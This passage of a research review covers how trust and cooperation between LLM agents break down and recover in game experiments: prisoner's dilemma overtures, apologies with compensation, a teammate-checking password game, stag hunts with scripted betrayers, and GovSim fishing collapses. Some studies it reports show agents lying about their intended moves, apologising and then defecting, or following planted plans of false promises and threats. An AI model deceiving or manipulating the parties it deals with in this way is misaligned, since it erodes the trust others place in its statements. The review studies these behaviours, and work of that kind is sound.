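Resilient cooperators can also correct the pessimism that persists when everyone defects. They show their willingness to cooperate in the first round of every game, so players who meet enough of them have evidence that cooperating might pay off.

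However, the experiment shows that cooperation can stop declining, not that it can recover after a collapse. On the first day, over 80% of players cooperated in the first round. The researchers also didn't vary the share of resilient cooperators. The nightly break may have helped stop the decline too. In the first game of a new day, cooperation in rounds nine and ten was 17.2 and 13.6 percentage points higher than in the last game of the day before. This rebound largely reversed each day's decline, but the simulation doesn't reproduce it.

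More than 40% of players initially behaved like resilient cooperators, but after others had repeatedly exploited them, some began defecting before their partners did. A study with only one session would have overestimated how many people keep cooperating when others exploit them.

### AI agents told to persist

*SODE* adapts this idea to LLM agents and varies the share of persistent cooperators. Each society had five agents running the same model, and every pair played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in each episode. The researchers told none, two or all of the agents to be resilient cooperators, with instructions that were more forgiving than the human players' behaviour. These agents were to treat an occasional defection as a mistake, punish it only briefly if at all, and then try to restore cooperation. They were also told not to defect just because the game was ending.

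In the societies with two persistent agents, half of every other agent's partners were persistent. For the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, these persistent partners raised the other agents' cooperation by 9 percentage points and delayed their first defection by 0.6 rounds. For the two non-reasoning models, they lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points and made the first defection come 1.4 rounds earlier.

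The study also suggests why the models differed. The researchers measured how much less often each model cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. A large drop means the model responds strongly to how its partner treats it.

| Model | Drop in cooperation after being exploited (percentage points) | Change in other agents' cooperation when two of five persist (percentage points) |
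|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93 | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47 | +11.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14 | −8.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 9 | +0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −28 | −11.5 |

The two models that responded most strongly to their partners gained the most from persistent partners. Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, which is consistent with its cooperating less with kinder partners. The comparison suggests that an overture works only if the partner treats cooperators better than defectors, which some models don't do. But five small models are too few to establish a rule, and Gemma fits the pattern poorly.

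The agents told to persist also did so imperfectly. In every model, they cooperated less in mixed societies than in societies where all five agents had the same instructions. The difference ranged from 3.5 percentage points for Qwen to 23.5 for Gemma. Some of it may come from the brief punishment that the instructions allowed.

The Qwen model's written reasoning shows one way an agent can reject an overture. It calculated that if the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is always better. This is correct for a single round, but it leaves out the later rounds that could make cooperation worthwhile. When the researchers reminded Qwen that maximizing the score in each round might not give the highest total, it distinguished more sharply between generous and exploitative partners. In mixed societies, the reminder also raised its cooperation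 and delayed defection. The reminder made little difference to Llama.

Pal and colleagues' experiment gives a rough estimate of how other models would respond to an overture, because a model that has just defected against a cooperating partner is in the same position as one that has just received it. In that position, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 almost always cooperated, GPT-5 did so about half the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o almost never did.

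But overtures tend to be unnecessary with the models that respond to them. Claude and GPT-5 returned to cooperation after mutual defection as well as after overtures, while GPT-4o kept defecting in both cases. An overture to Gemini could even be counterproductive, because Gemini cooperated far more often after mutual defection than after exploiting its partner.

Neither experiment varied when the overture came. A direct test would give LLM agents a record of settled mutual defection and have a programmed partner cooperate for two rounds, either immediately, after a delay or at regular intervals. It would also need a control partner that keeps defecting, to measure how often the agents return to cooperation without an overture. Every version should have the same total number of rounds, so that payoffs lost while waiting count against a late overture.

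The game records from *SODE* may already partly answer this question. One of its programmed partners cooperated with probability 0.36 after a round of mutual defection, and another with probability 0.15, so the records should include overtures at many points in the 30-round games. Measuring how often each model reciprocated and how long the cooperation then lasted would show whether an overture is worth making.

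## Do apologies and a reliable record rebuild trust between AI agents?

An agent makes an overture by inviting cooperation through a move in the game. Agents that can talk can also apologise for what they did or promise to do better, or they can say nothing and behave well until the others notice. Psychologists have compared these options in people, and two studies from 2026 test them on AI agents, one with teammates that make errors and the other with partners that defect.

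### How people's trust came back

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a trust game. In each round a player had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return. The researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance, though the players thought the partner was another participant. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

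Before the first two rounds, half of the players also received notes falsely promising them $12. Before the third round, some players received a promise of $9 in every round, some received an apology that admitted fault and expressed regret, some received both, and some received neither. The table shows how each kind of message changed the share of players who passed their money, compared with players who received no messages at all. The figures come from a statistical model that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the players' choices.

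| Change in share passing (percentage points) | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Earlier lies | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

Good behaviour was enough to restore trust when the partner hadn't lied. The projected earnings imply that about 89% of players who received no messages would eventually pass their money. With a promise, trust recovered a few rounds sooner but no more fully, and the apology had no significant effect.

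After the lies, the projected share was only about 52%. Lying also weakened the later promise, which raised passing in round three by about 7 points instead of 58. Lost money may have caused some of this damage, because the false notes had persuaded more players to pass in round two, when the partner kept everything.

The experiment made recovery easier than it usually is, because players learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept their own money. A player who had stopped trusting could therefore still see the partner improve. Outside the experiment, someone who stops relying on a partner usually can't see this.

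The apology may have failed because it offered no explanation and no repayment. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which participants judged a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. Apologising worked better than denial when the accusation was incompetence, and worse when it was dishonesty. People apparently forgive mistakes more easily than deliberate wrongs, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

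### Paying to check a teammate's work

Chen studies mistakes using a survival game in which four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each agent knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, which supplies one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Agents start with four coins. Those that escape score the number of coins they have left, and the rest score zero.

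An agent that volunteers without checking risks its score on its teammates' answers. Suppose it has four coins, is sure of two teammates and thinks the third is wrong with probability e. Volunteering immediately earns it 4 × (1 − e) on average. Checking first leaves it three coins, and if nobody else volunteers in that round, it also has a one-in-four chance of being eliminated. It then expects 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so checking is worthwhile only if e is above about 44%. Without the elimination risk, the threshold would be 25%. Frequent checking is therefore a sign that an agent seriously doubts its teammates or misjudges the odds.

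Three of the four agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, called D, followed a script that made it right in some games and wrong in others. The copies carried into each new game a summary of the earlier ones, but nobody told them when D had been wrong. They had to infer it from conflicting answers or from the death of a teammate who had volunteered.

Models differ in how much they check strangers. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had the same prompt but no summary of past games. The difference between the two shows how much a teammate's record changes the model's behaviour.

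| Checks per game | No memory of past games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the four larger models checked roughly 60–85% less than their memoryless versions. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checking a little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all.

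A model might check less because it has learned that checking has serious drawbacks. Chen argues against this explanation, saying that such a model would check less regardless of D's record. The argument works for Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all checked more after D's early error, even though the last column counts only the games in which D was right. It works less well for Sonnet, which checked equally often with and without that error. Learning to work as a team may also have reduced checking. One Opus agent wrote that the group had settled into a pattern of everyone escaping in a single round, and shorter games leave less time for checking.

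### Why trust returns slowly after a failure

D's reliable play after an error reduced checking, but more slowly than a clean record did. Most models didn't return to their lowest level of checking within the eleven games. An error in the first game mainly stops trust from forming, so a better test of recovery is a schedule in which D was right three times, wrong twice and then right six times. In the games where D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks under this schedule, compared with 1.3 when D never failed. Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2.

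The evidence partly justifies this slow recovery, although it resembles people's bias towards bad impressions. An unbiased observer would also regain trust slowly. Suppose an agent starts by treating every possible error rate for D as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After three right answers, it would estimate D's error rate at 20%. If D's first answer were wrong, the agent would need seven right answers after that to reach the same estimate.

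The effect of clustered failures is harder to explain this way. When D failed in games one and two, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D's puzzle and Opus 53%. When D failed in games one and five, Sonnet aimed 24% there and Opus 37%. An agent that only counted errors would be more suspicious of the first partner until game five. From then on, both records contain two errors, and the second has the more recent one. Chen suggests that two failures in a row lead an agent to summarise its teammate as unreliable, while two separate failures rarely do.

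The clustering changed whom the agents checked, but not how much. Opus made 2.2 checks per game after clustered failures and 2.3 after separate ones, and Sonnet made 2.1 in both cases. The effect is clearest when a relationship begins with a run of failures. When D instead failed in games four and five, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than after separate failures, although this average includes three games before any failure.

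Models also differed in which teammates they checked. After one early error, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%, compared with 3%. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory. Chen describes them as re-checking the whole team, including agents that had never failed. But they singled D out after two early errors in a row, so they may need more evidence before focusing on one teammate.

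A good early record didn't always protect D from suspicion. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if its two failures had followed three good games, and 55% if D had failed from the start. But GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained more suspicious of D when it had first proved reliable. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, so the differences between models are rough estimates.

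Lasting distrust hurt performance in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game when D sometimes failed, and its agents survived only 44% of the time. Nearly all of its deaths came from rounds where nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1 checked least and had the highest score under every schedule. Cautious models would do better in a game with a milder penalty for delay.

These results apply more directly to unreliable teammates than to partners that defect. D gained nothing from a wrong answer and couldn't react to suspicion. A defector does gain from defecting, and it may behave well to get others to stop checking. Ten correct answers in a row are good evidence that a teammate can do arithmetic, but ten rounds of cooperation are weaker evidence that a partner will keep cooperating, because it could be waiting for a more profitable moment to defect.

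### Trustworthy agents that still defect

Asking agents how much they trust each other is easier than checking, which costs coins, but their answers may not match their behaviour. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' scores on a trust questionnaire from psychology with how easily the models persuaded one another and how willing they were to collaborate financially. The scores were at best weakly related to this behaviour, and in some cases the relationship was strongly negative.

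*When Agents Lie* suggests that agents can report more trust in one another without cooperating more. In its restaurant game, five agents split the bill, which rewards each for ordering the expensive meal. In groups that mixed Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.2, the agents at first said they would order the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. Their stated trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although the appendix shows much smaller rises in some of these groups. Every agent ordered the expensive meal throughout and earned 2 points a round, when each could have earned 3 if all had ordered the cheap one.

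The agents had good reason to raise their ratings, because their partners had become honest. But a reliable record only makes an agent's behavior predictable, and that behavior may be defection. Some agents also cooperated without keeping their word. Groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their word 98% of the time, usually by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, and still earned almost the full benefit of cooperation.

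### When language models apologise

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies for defection in the prisoner's dilemma. They gave two copies of the same model an invented result for the round just played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list. Both then saw these decisions and made one more move. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. A lone defector received 0 and its victim 10. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 or 5, and mutual defection 6 or 8, depending on the version.

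The study covers four models and 8,640 of these two-agent trials. In 480 trials, the agents knew only the latest result. In 7,680, they also received an invented account of the round before, including who had apologised. In the remaining 480, an apologising agent could also offer compensation.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent and sometimes apologised even after mutual cooperation. Mistral Large 3 almost always apologised when it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

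The next table shows how often the agents cooperated after an apology for defecting. It combines the trials with and without an earlier round.

| Model | Apologiser, after exploiting its partner | Partner it had exploited | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Partner, after mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
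| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

After mutual defection, three of the four models tended to cooperate if they apologised. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, so there are too few trials without an apology to show whether apologising made a difference. Both might have cooperated without it. In the earlier experiment by Pal and colleagues, which involved no apologies, GPT-5 nearly always cooperated after mutual defection.

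Claude apologised in some trials but not others, which allows a comparison. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. Its partner cooperated 76% of the time after an apology and 46% without one. The invented history may explain part of this gap. Claude apologised in about 70% of these trials when the prompt reported that both agents had apologised in the previous round, but in only 23% when it reported that Claude alone had. A history of shared apologies could make an agent more willing both to apologise and to cooperate, even if the new apology itself had no effect.

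The existing data could show how much of the gap remains without this influence. Each decision came from a separate prompt, so two trials with identical payoffs and history differ only through the randomness in the model's replies. Comparing only such trials would be close to randomly assigning which agents apologise. If the gap remained, it would be good evidence that the apology, or the wording that came with it, changed what the agents did next. Ufeoshi and colleagues report a gap in the same direction when the agents saw no earlier round, so history is unlikely to explain all of it.

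Mistral sometimes apologised and then defected. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time when it had apologised and 94% when it hadn't. When its partner had exploited it and the prompt gave no earlier history, both copies apologised and then defected in all 30 trials.

Some of these broken promises may be mistakes, because the prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, and agents occasionally confused the two. One Claude agent proposed that both should "cooperate with OptionA" and then chose A, so it did what it had said it would but mislabeled defection as cooperation. To tell such a mistake from a deliberate lie, researchers would need to check whether the agent can correctly state what each option does.

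### Why a forgiven agent may still meet defection

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising for exploiting a partner, but the partner often defected in the same round. The partner may have rejected the apology, or it may have been imposing the single round of punishment that comes before renewed cooperation under contrite tit-for-tat. The experiment ended after one move, so the results don't show whether the partner would have kept defecting.

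The apologies may have made partners more forgiving. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never cooperated immediately after being exploited. Here, their successors cooperated at that point 66% and 46% of the time, respectively, when the offender had apologised. But the models, payoffs and prompts all differed between the experiments, so the apology is only one possible explanation.

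### Adding compensation to an apology

An agent can apologise without losing anything, even if it plans to defect again. In the last 480 trials, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising agent take over some of its partner's penalty points. An agent that had exploited its partner had 0 penalty points and the partner had 10, so taking over 5 would leave them even. All four models apologised every time they exploited a partner, but they differed in how often they took over points and in what happened next.

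| After exploiting the partner | Apologies with compensation | Average transfer | Both cooperated after compensation | Both cooperated after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

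The Gemini result is the best evidence that compensation can persuade a victim to cooperate again. Gemini cooperated after all 30 of its apologies, so whether mutual cooperation resumed depended entirely on the partner. The partner cooperated every time it received compensation and defected in 18 of the 22 cases when it didn't. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, although the wording of the apologies may also have helped. In one exchange, Gemini transferred five points and explained that it was sharing the penalty equally. In another, it promised to cooperate but said it couldn't take on extra points, and the partner defected.

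With Claude, by contrast, mutual cooperation was less common after compensation than after an apology alone, and six of the 14 compensated apologies led to mutual defection. The numbers are small, and some of Claude's messages again recommended the wrong option. For example, one agent transferred two points while proposing that both play Option A, and both then defected.

Mistral compensated its partner in all 30 cases and cooperated in 18, but its partner cooperated in only one. Mistral also offered compensation after every round of mutual defection, an average of 2 points. Both copies were in the same position after those rounds, so their transfers probably largely cancelled out. Both defected again in 21 of those 30 trials.

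Larger transfers didn't reliably bring more cooperation either. Claude and Mistral transferred similar amounts on average, but their partners responded very differently. Whether compensation works seems to depend on the receiving model. The Gemini agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* responded well when the other player gave up some of its own payoff without saying anything, but that was a single test.

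An experimenter could separate these influences by writing the messages instead of leaving them to the agents. After a real defection in a longer game, the program would randomly send the victim an apology, a promise, compensation, some combination of these or an irrelevant sentence. The offender would then cooperate in some games and defect in others, regardless of the message. Ten further rounds would show whether a victim that defects at first cooperates again later, and whether it learns to ignore apologies that the offender doesn't honour.

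### Messages about the next move

The promise in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment told players what to expect in the next round, while the apology only expressed regret about the last one. This may be why people responded to the promise and not the apology. The AI agents' apologies don't allow the same comparison, because many of them also proposed or promised cooperation.

Regular messages about future moves can make language models' choices much steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, with four small open models. In half of the games, each agent could send one sentence before every move. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, both players also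 chose the cooperative move 26 to 30 percentage points more often, depending on the game.

When they couldn't send messages, two of the models mostly alternated between cooperating and defecting each round. Someone who watched only a few rounds might have mistaken this for a collapse and recovery. Messages were available from the first round, so the experiment shows that talking can keep cooperation steady but doesn't test whether it can repair a breach. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and significantly less steady in five.

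Messages are also risky when the agents run on different models. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 Maverick tended to treat the others' announcements as commitments. When one Llama agent played with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned 0.02 points a round on average, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. With four GPT agents, it earned 0.82 and each of them earned 2.37. These gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, and they grew when Llama announced last and could read everyone else's message. Ufeoshi and colleagues paired each model only with a copy of itself, so an apology that reassures one Gemini agent about another might have no effect on a different model, or might leave a more trusting one open to a second betrayal.

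## Can a whole group of AI agents recover?

Two agents can end a feud if one offers to cooperate and the other accepts. A group of four contains six pairs, and if each pair has an independent 90% chance of repair, all six recover only 53% of the time. A single agent that keeps defecting can also lead the others to stop cooperating again, as the free-rider did in the earlier public goods example. The harm depends on whether the others can manage without that agent.

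### When everyone has to cooperate

In a strict version of the stag hunt, the stag hunt fails if even one agent doesn't join. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) had four AI agents choose between hunting a stag together and hunting hares alone. Each agent earned 10 if all four hunted stag. An agent that hunted hare earned 3 whatever the others did, and an agent that hunted stag earned nothing if any other agent hunted hare.

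An agent therefore expects to gain from hunting stag only if it believes the chance that all three others will join in is above 30%. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67% likely to hunt stag for the chance to reach 30%. In a group of ten with the same payoffs, each of the other nine would have to be about 87% likely to do so.

The main experiment used four models: Mixtral, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each game lasted five rounds, and agents could see the full record. Before each move, every agent broadcast one word to the others. In some games, the researchers replaced one or two agents with a program that always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare either every time or half the time. The table shows how often the remaining agents hunted stag.

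| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No betrayer | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One that betrays half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| One that always betrays | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two that always betray | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |

The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the betrayal by the next round. But no group could recover if the betrayer never hunted stag, because the payoff of 10 was then impossible. Those games show how long agents kept trying, not whether a group can recover.

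The half-time betrayer is more informative. The group could still have succeeded in about half the rounds, yet all four agents hunted stag in only 12%. Groups without a betrayer succeeded in 77% of rounds, and the same rate in the rounds where success was possible would have given about 38% overall. The agents seem to have lost confidence in one another as well as in the betrayer.

If the other three had all kept hunting stag, each would have averaged 5 points a round. Instead they averaged 2.37, less than the 3 they could have had by always hunting hare. But it makes sense for an agent to keep hunting stag only if it thinks each of the other two is at least 77% likely to do the same, and by the end they were hunting stag only 48% of the time.

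The models also reacted very differently to constant betrayal. After the first betrayal, Mixtral hunted hare for the rest of the game in all 13 of its trials and DeepSeek in all 19, while Llama did so in 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15. After the betrayer had exploited it for four rounds, one Qwen agent reasoned that the repeated cooperative words "might indicate a growing trust among the players".

Every group contained Mixtral or DeepSeek as an ordinary member, since the program replaced only one agent. If these models had kept hunting hare, the group would not have recovered even if the betrayer had gone back to hunting stag. They might have returned to stag if they had seen the betrayer hunt it, but it never did. An agent's reaction can also depend on the other agents in its group. GPT-4o always ended up hunting hare permanently in groups of four, but did so in fewer than half of its trials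 in groups of five and six.

A further difficulty in larger groups is that an agent may not hear from everyone. El Mir and colleagues tested this without a betrayer by limiting which messages agents could see. When the prompt mentioned the limit, all four agents hunted stag in at most 5% of rounds. When the program applied the limit without mentioning it, they did so in 80–100%. The researchers conclude that agents cooperate less when they worry about players they can't observe. However, the prompts that mentioned the limit also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether cooperating was safe, and that instruction alone could have made them cooperate less.

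### Restoring a resource and restoring trust

Groups can recover more easily when they share a resource, at least at first. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

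The models of the time did this badly. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all twelve months in 53% of runs across this scenario and two similar ones about grazing and pollution. Most of the 15 models never did. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount kept the resource alive four months longer on average.

Newer models have done better. In *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025) largely reproduced the original results, then tested more models, including DeepSeek-R1. Models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. In the public goods game, by contrast, the o1-mini agents free-rode. One possible reason for the difference is that even a selfish agent that thinks ahead can predict that an empty lake will earn it nothing.

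Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established group could cope with a defector. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined. The newcomer was told to maximize its own profit and didn't know about the group's earlier agreements. Some groups coped, but the survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival, then cut back after the others discussed the problem with it. This is a rare example of LLM agents persuading a defector to cooperate, though the newcomer also had a selfish reason to preserve the lake.

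Survival figures don't show whether a group avoided overfishing or overfished and then recovered. To recover, a group must catch less than the sustainable amount for a while. Suppose overfishing has reduced the stock to 20 tons. If the agents now catch 10 tons in total each month, the remaining 10 double to 20 and the stock never grows beyond that. If they instead catch nothing for two months, the stock grows to 80 tons. They can then catch 30 tons in the third month and 50 in every month after that. Both plans yield 30 tons over the first three months, but the second then yields 40 tons a month more than the first.

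The agents therefore need to trust one another most when few fish are left, because any agent that fishes during the pause gains at the others' expense. A resource can also recover without trust returning, for example if an outside authority closes the lake for two months. Once the stock has fallen below 5 tons, the fish won't come back even if the agents fully reconcile.

### How quickly one agent can empty the lake

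Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, report that one uncooperative agent can cause collapse within one to seven rounds. They tested groups of four agents in GovSim, where one agent in each group followed an uncooperative plan, such as taking as much as possible, making false promises, issuing threats or hoarding out of fear. The table averages the results over all six plans.

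| Average rounds survived, out of 12 | All four cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Among cooperative groups, only those running one of the two GPT models always preserved the resource, although the study's summary states that all of them did. Groups running Mistral 7B emptied the lake in the first round even without an uncooperative member. With an uncooperative member, groups running GPT-5-mini or Mistral Large still lasted all twelve rounds in a fifth of their runs.

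A calculation with GovSim's rules shows why the others' reaction matters. Under one of the greedy plans, an agent takes 25 tons a round. If the other three continue to take 10 each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 90, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth round. The three could prevent this by taking about 8 tons each from the first round. If they wait until the second round, they have to cut their catches to 6.7 tons each to stop the decline. In the third round they have to cut them to 3.3 tons, and by the fourth they can't stop the decline even by taking nothing.

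So the three can save the lake without making peace with the greedy agent, but only by accepting less than a third of its catch. They would have to react quickly, and their restraint could encourage the greedy agent to take more.

Retaliation is riskier here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Under one plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested, an agent threatened to take 40 tons in every remaining round if anyone took more than 8. This resembles the rule of never forgiving, except that the punishment also destroys the resource it was meant to protect. Groups with such an agent lasted longest, because the agent cooperated until somebody broke the limit.

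The researchers did not test ways to restore cooperation, but they did test whether other language models could detect the uncooperative agents. Some of these agents' behaviours went largely unnoticed.

### Scoring how well a group withstands a disruption

To measure recovery more directly, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, proposed a score for what they call cooperative resilience: a group's ability to prepare for, resist, recover from and adapt to events that threaten its members' joint welfare. The score compares a disrupted run with an undisturbed one. It divides the time after the disruption into a failure phase, which ends when things are at their worst, and a recovery phase, which lasts until the end of the observation period. For a single measure of welfare,

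score = (t + F × a + G × b) / (t + a + b).

Here t is the time before the disruption, and a and b are the lengths of the failure and recovery phases. F is the group's total welfare during the failure phase divided by the undisturbed group's total over the same period. G is the same ratio for the recovery phase. A score of 1 means the disruption made no difference overall.

Suppose an undisturbed group always has 20 apples on its trees. In the disrupted run, the number starts to fall at step 10, reaches its lowest point at step 20, and then changes steadily until step 40. Three groups could do as follows:

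| | Lowest number of apples | Final number of apples | F | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fall, strong recovery | 4 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Deep fall, no recovery | 4 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Shallower fall, no recovery | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

For the first group, the score is (10 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.50 × 20)/40 = 0.65. The third group never recovers, but it has the same score because it lost less to begin with. The overall score can't show whether a group recovered, so researchers have to report the final level alongside it. The score also depends on when the disruption begins. If the same events began at step 100, the first two groups would score 0.89 and 0.85, which would make a strong recovery look hardly better than none.

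When there are several disruptions, the method rewards improvement by multiplying the average of two successive scores by 1 plus the change from the first to the second. Scores of 0.6 and then 0.8 combine to 0.84, while the reverse order gives 0.56. The method then combines measures of welfare, such as apples, surviving trees and equality, using the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the lowest value. A group that scores 0.9 on one measure and 0.3 on another gets 0.45 overall.

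Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues applied the score to agents harvesting apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grow back faster when more remain, and a tree disappears once someone takes its last apple. The researchers added two programs that overharvested for a while. After these programs left, the apple supply in groups of GPT-4 agents began to move back towards its normal course, but in groups of simpler agents trained by trial and error, it kept changing at the same rate as before.

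This suggests that a group of language models can begin to recover once the defectors are gone. But the evidence comes from a few sets of five runs, and the GPT-4 agents did worse than the trained ones after a sudden loss of apples.

### People and language models in the same orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, December 2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in this orchard. A program that overharvested was present throughout, and apples suddenly disappeared up to three times per game. Each group played nine increasingly difficult versions, either with or without a way to communicate.

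The human groups had consistently higher resilience scores and did almost as well without communication as with it. Without communication, the GPT-4 groups did much worse as the disruptions became more severe. Communication helped them considerably, but they still did badly in the hardest versions and typically used up all the apples by the end. People tended to leave the last apple on a tree. In games four times as long, where apples also grew back more slowly, human groups still had about 60% of their trees at the end.

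Most messages from both people and agents shared information about the orchard, and very few proposed or confirmed a joint plan, so agreements were not the main way communication helped the agents. The researchers suggest that people who could talk may have worked together to keep the overharvesting program away from the apples, which would have contained the defector without getting it to cooperate.

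The 2024 method scores each group against its own undisturbed behaviour, so a group that always destroys its orchard could score close to 1. The 2025 comparison avoids this by using one reference level for all groups, but a group that harvests badly under normal conditions then gets a low score even if it returns completely to its usual level. Some of the gap between people and GPT-4 may therefore reflect how well each manages the orchard under normal conditions rather than how well it recovers.

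The comparison also used an old model that played from written descriptions of a map. Because the overharvesting program was never removed, the experiment tested how groups cope with continuing defection, which is harder than recovering after the defection stops.

### Training agents to keep the last apple

The resilience score can also help train agents. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) recorded 500 games in which two agents moved at random around a single apple tree, and ranked the games by resilience. They then looked for a reward function (a rule that gives agents points for each situation) that would have given more points to the more resilient games. They trained new agents on a mixture of these points and points for eating apples.

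The researchers tested these agents with three disruptions: a loss of apples, a period of slower growth, and a period in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of games, much less often than agents trained in standard ways. They also ate more apples overall. They were significantly more resilient than agents rewarded only for eating, but not significantly more than agents trained with QMIX, an established method for teams. In a larger orchard with four agents, an agent ate the last apple in 6 of 50 games, compared with 25 of 50 for agents rewarded only for eating.

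Rewarding resilience alone was less successful. Some of those agents preserved the apples by eating hardly any, so no one benefited. The best reward function also relied on features that the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. The agents were small trained programs, not language models. The method mainly prevented collapse, because no reward could bring the tree back once an agent had eaten the last apple.

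### Reputation among changing partners

In a large group, an agent often deals with new partners, who don't know how it has treated others and so can't reward or punish it for that. A reputation system gives them this information.

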